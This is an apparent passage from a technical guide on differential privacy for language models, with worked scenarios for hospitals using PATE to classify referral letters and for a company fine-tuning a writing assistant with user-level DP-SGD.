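A data holder that needs a small model and has no public text can combine DP-SGD with distillation into a student model. Flemings and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Text Generation*, trained GPT-2 Large with DP-SGD and used it to generate synthetic text. They then trained a student about a tenth of its size on that text and on the larger model's token probabilities, without adding more noise. At ε = 2, the student's perplexity on patent text was at least 9 points better than the alternatives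 they tested.

### A hospital group that classifies referral letters

Suppose 12 hospitals want to predict from a referral letter which of four clinics will treat the patient. They have 48,000 letters, one per patient, but are not allowed to pool them. They also have an open model with 8 billion weights and 500 artificial letters that contain no patient data. Staff cannot label the artificial letters reliably because the answer depends on how past cases turned out.

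The weights are available, so noisy gradient training is possible, but the ban on pooling makes PATE attractive. The task has only four labels, and a student can classify any number of letters. Each hospital divides its 4,000 patients among 50 teachers, which are adapters on the shared base model. Across the 12 hospitals, that makes 600 teachers with 80 patients each. One teacher per hospital would be too few, because the noise added to the vote counts would obscure the result of only 12 votes.

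For 500 answers, GNMax with σ = 87 has a worst-case ε of just under 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Noise changes the winner 2.5% of the time when the teachers split 420 to 180, and about 16% of the time when they split 360 to 240. A patient with letters at two hospitals could change two votes, which would raise that patient's ε to about 4.

If letters average 500 tokens, training the teachers for three passes and labelling the artificial letters each take less than two hours on one good GPU. Each hospital sends 2,000 vote counts to the aggregator once. With DP-SGD and an adapter of 20 million weights, each hospital would send about 80 MB at every update, or 16 GB over 200 updates.

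The main risk is that 80 letters are too few to learn the pattern, or that referral habits differ too much between hospitals. A secret trial of the vote on held-back letters, without noise, would show either problem. If the vote is poor, DP-SGD across the hospitals is worth the extra work. If the rules changed to let the hospitals pool the letters, I would choose a private adapter from the start.

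### A company that fine-tunes a writing assistant

Suppose a company wants its writing assistant to learn from messages by 50,000 users. It has an open model with 8 billion weights and expects to generate 2 million tokens a day. A private adapter fits much better than an ensemble that answers users directly, which is impractical for free text at this volume. With PMixED, the private data had almost no influence even when the budget was one million tokens, which this company would use in half a day.

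To protect all of a user's data, the company joins ten of the user's messages into a single training example of about 2,000 tokens. Each update uses about 5,000 randomly chosen users and clips each user's gradient once. Over 200 updates, the average user is chosen about 20 times. For ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a standard approximation gives σ of about 2.3, so the noise on each number in the average gradient is about 0.0005C. The company should confirm σ with an exact privacy accountant before training.

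The run takes about 67 hours on one GPU with ghost clipping, or a little over eight hours on eight GPUs. Ordinary fine-tuning with three passes would take about seven hours on one GPU. The company can start from JAX-Privacy, an open-source library that supplied parts of VaultGemma's training system and is described in Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

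With only 500 users, the noise would be nearly a hundred times as large, and the company would probably do better to leave their messages out. Even with 50,000 users, the company should not expect the assistant to learn product codes or prices that appear in only a few messages.

If the company insists on a closed model, it can train a small open model with DP-SGD, use that model to write artificial messages, and put those messages in the closed model's prompt. The provider would then not see any messages from the training set, but it would still see every draft that users ask the assistant to improve.
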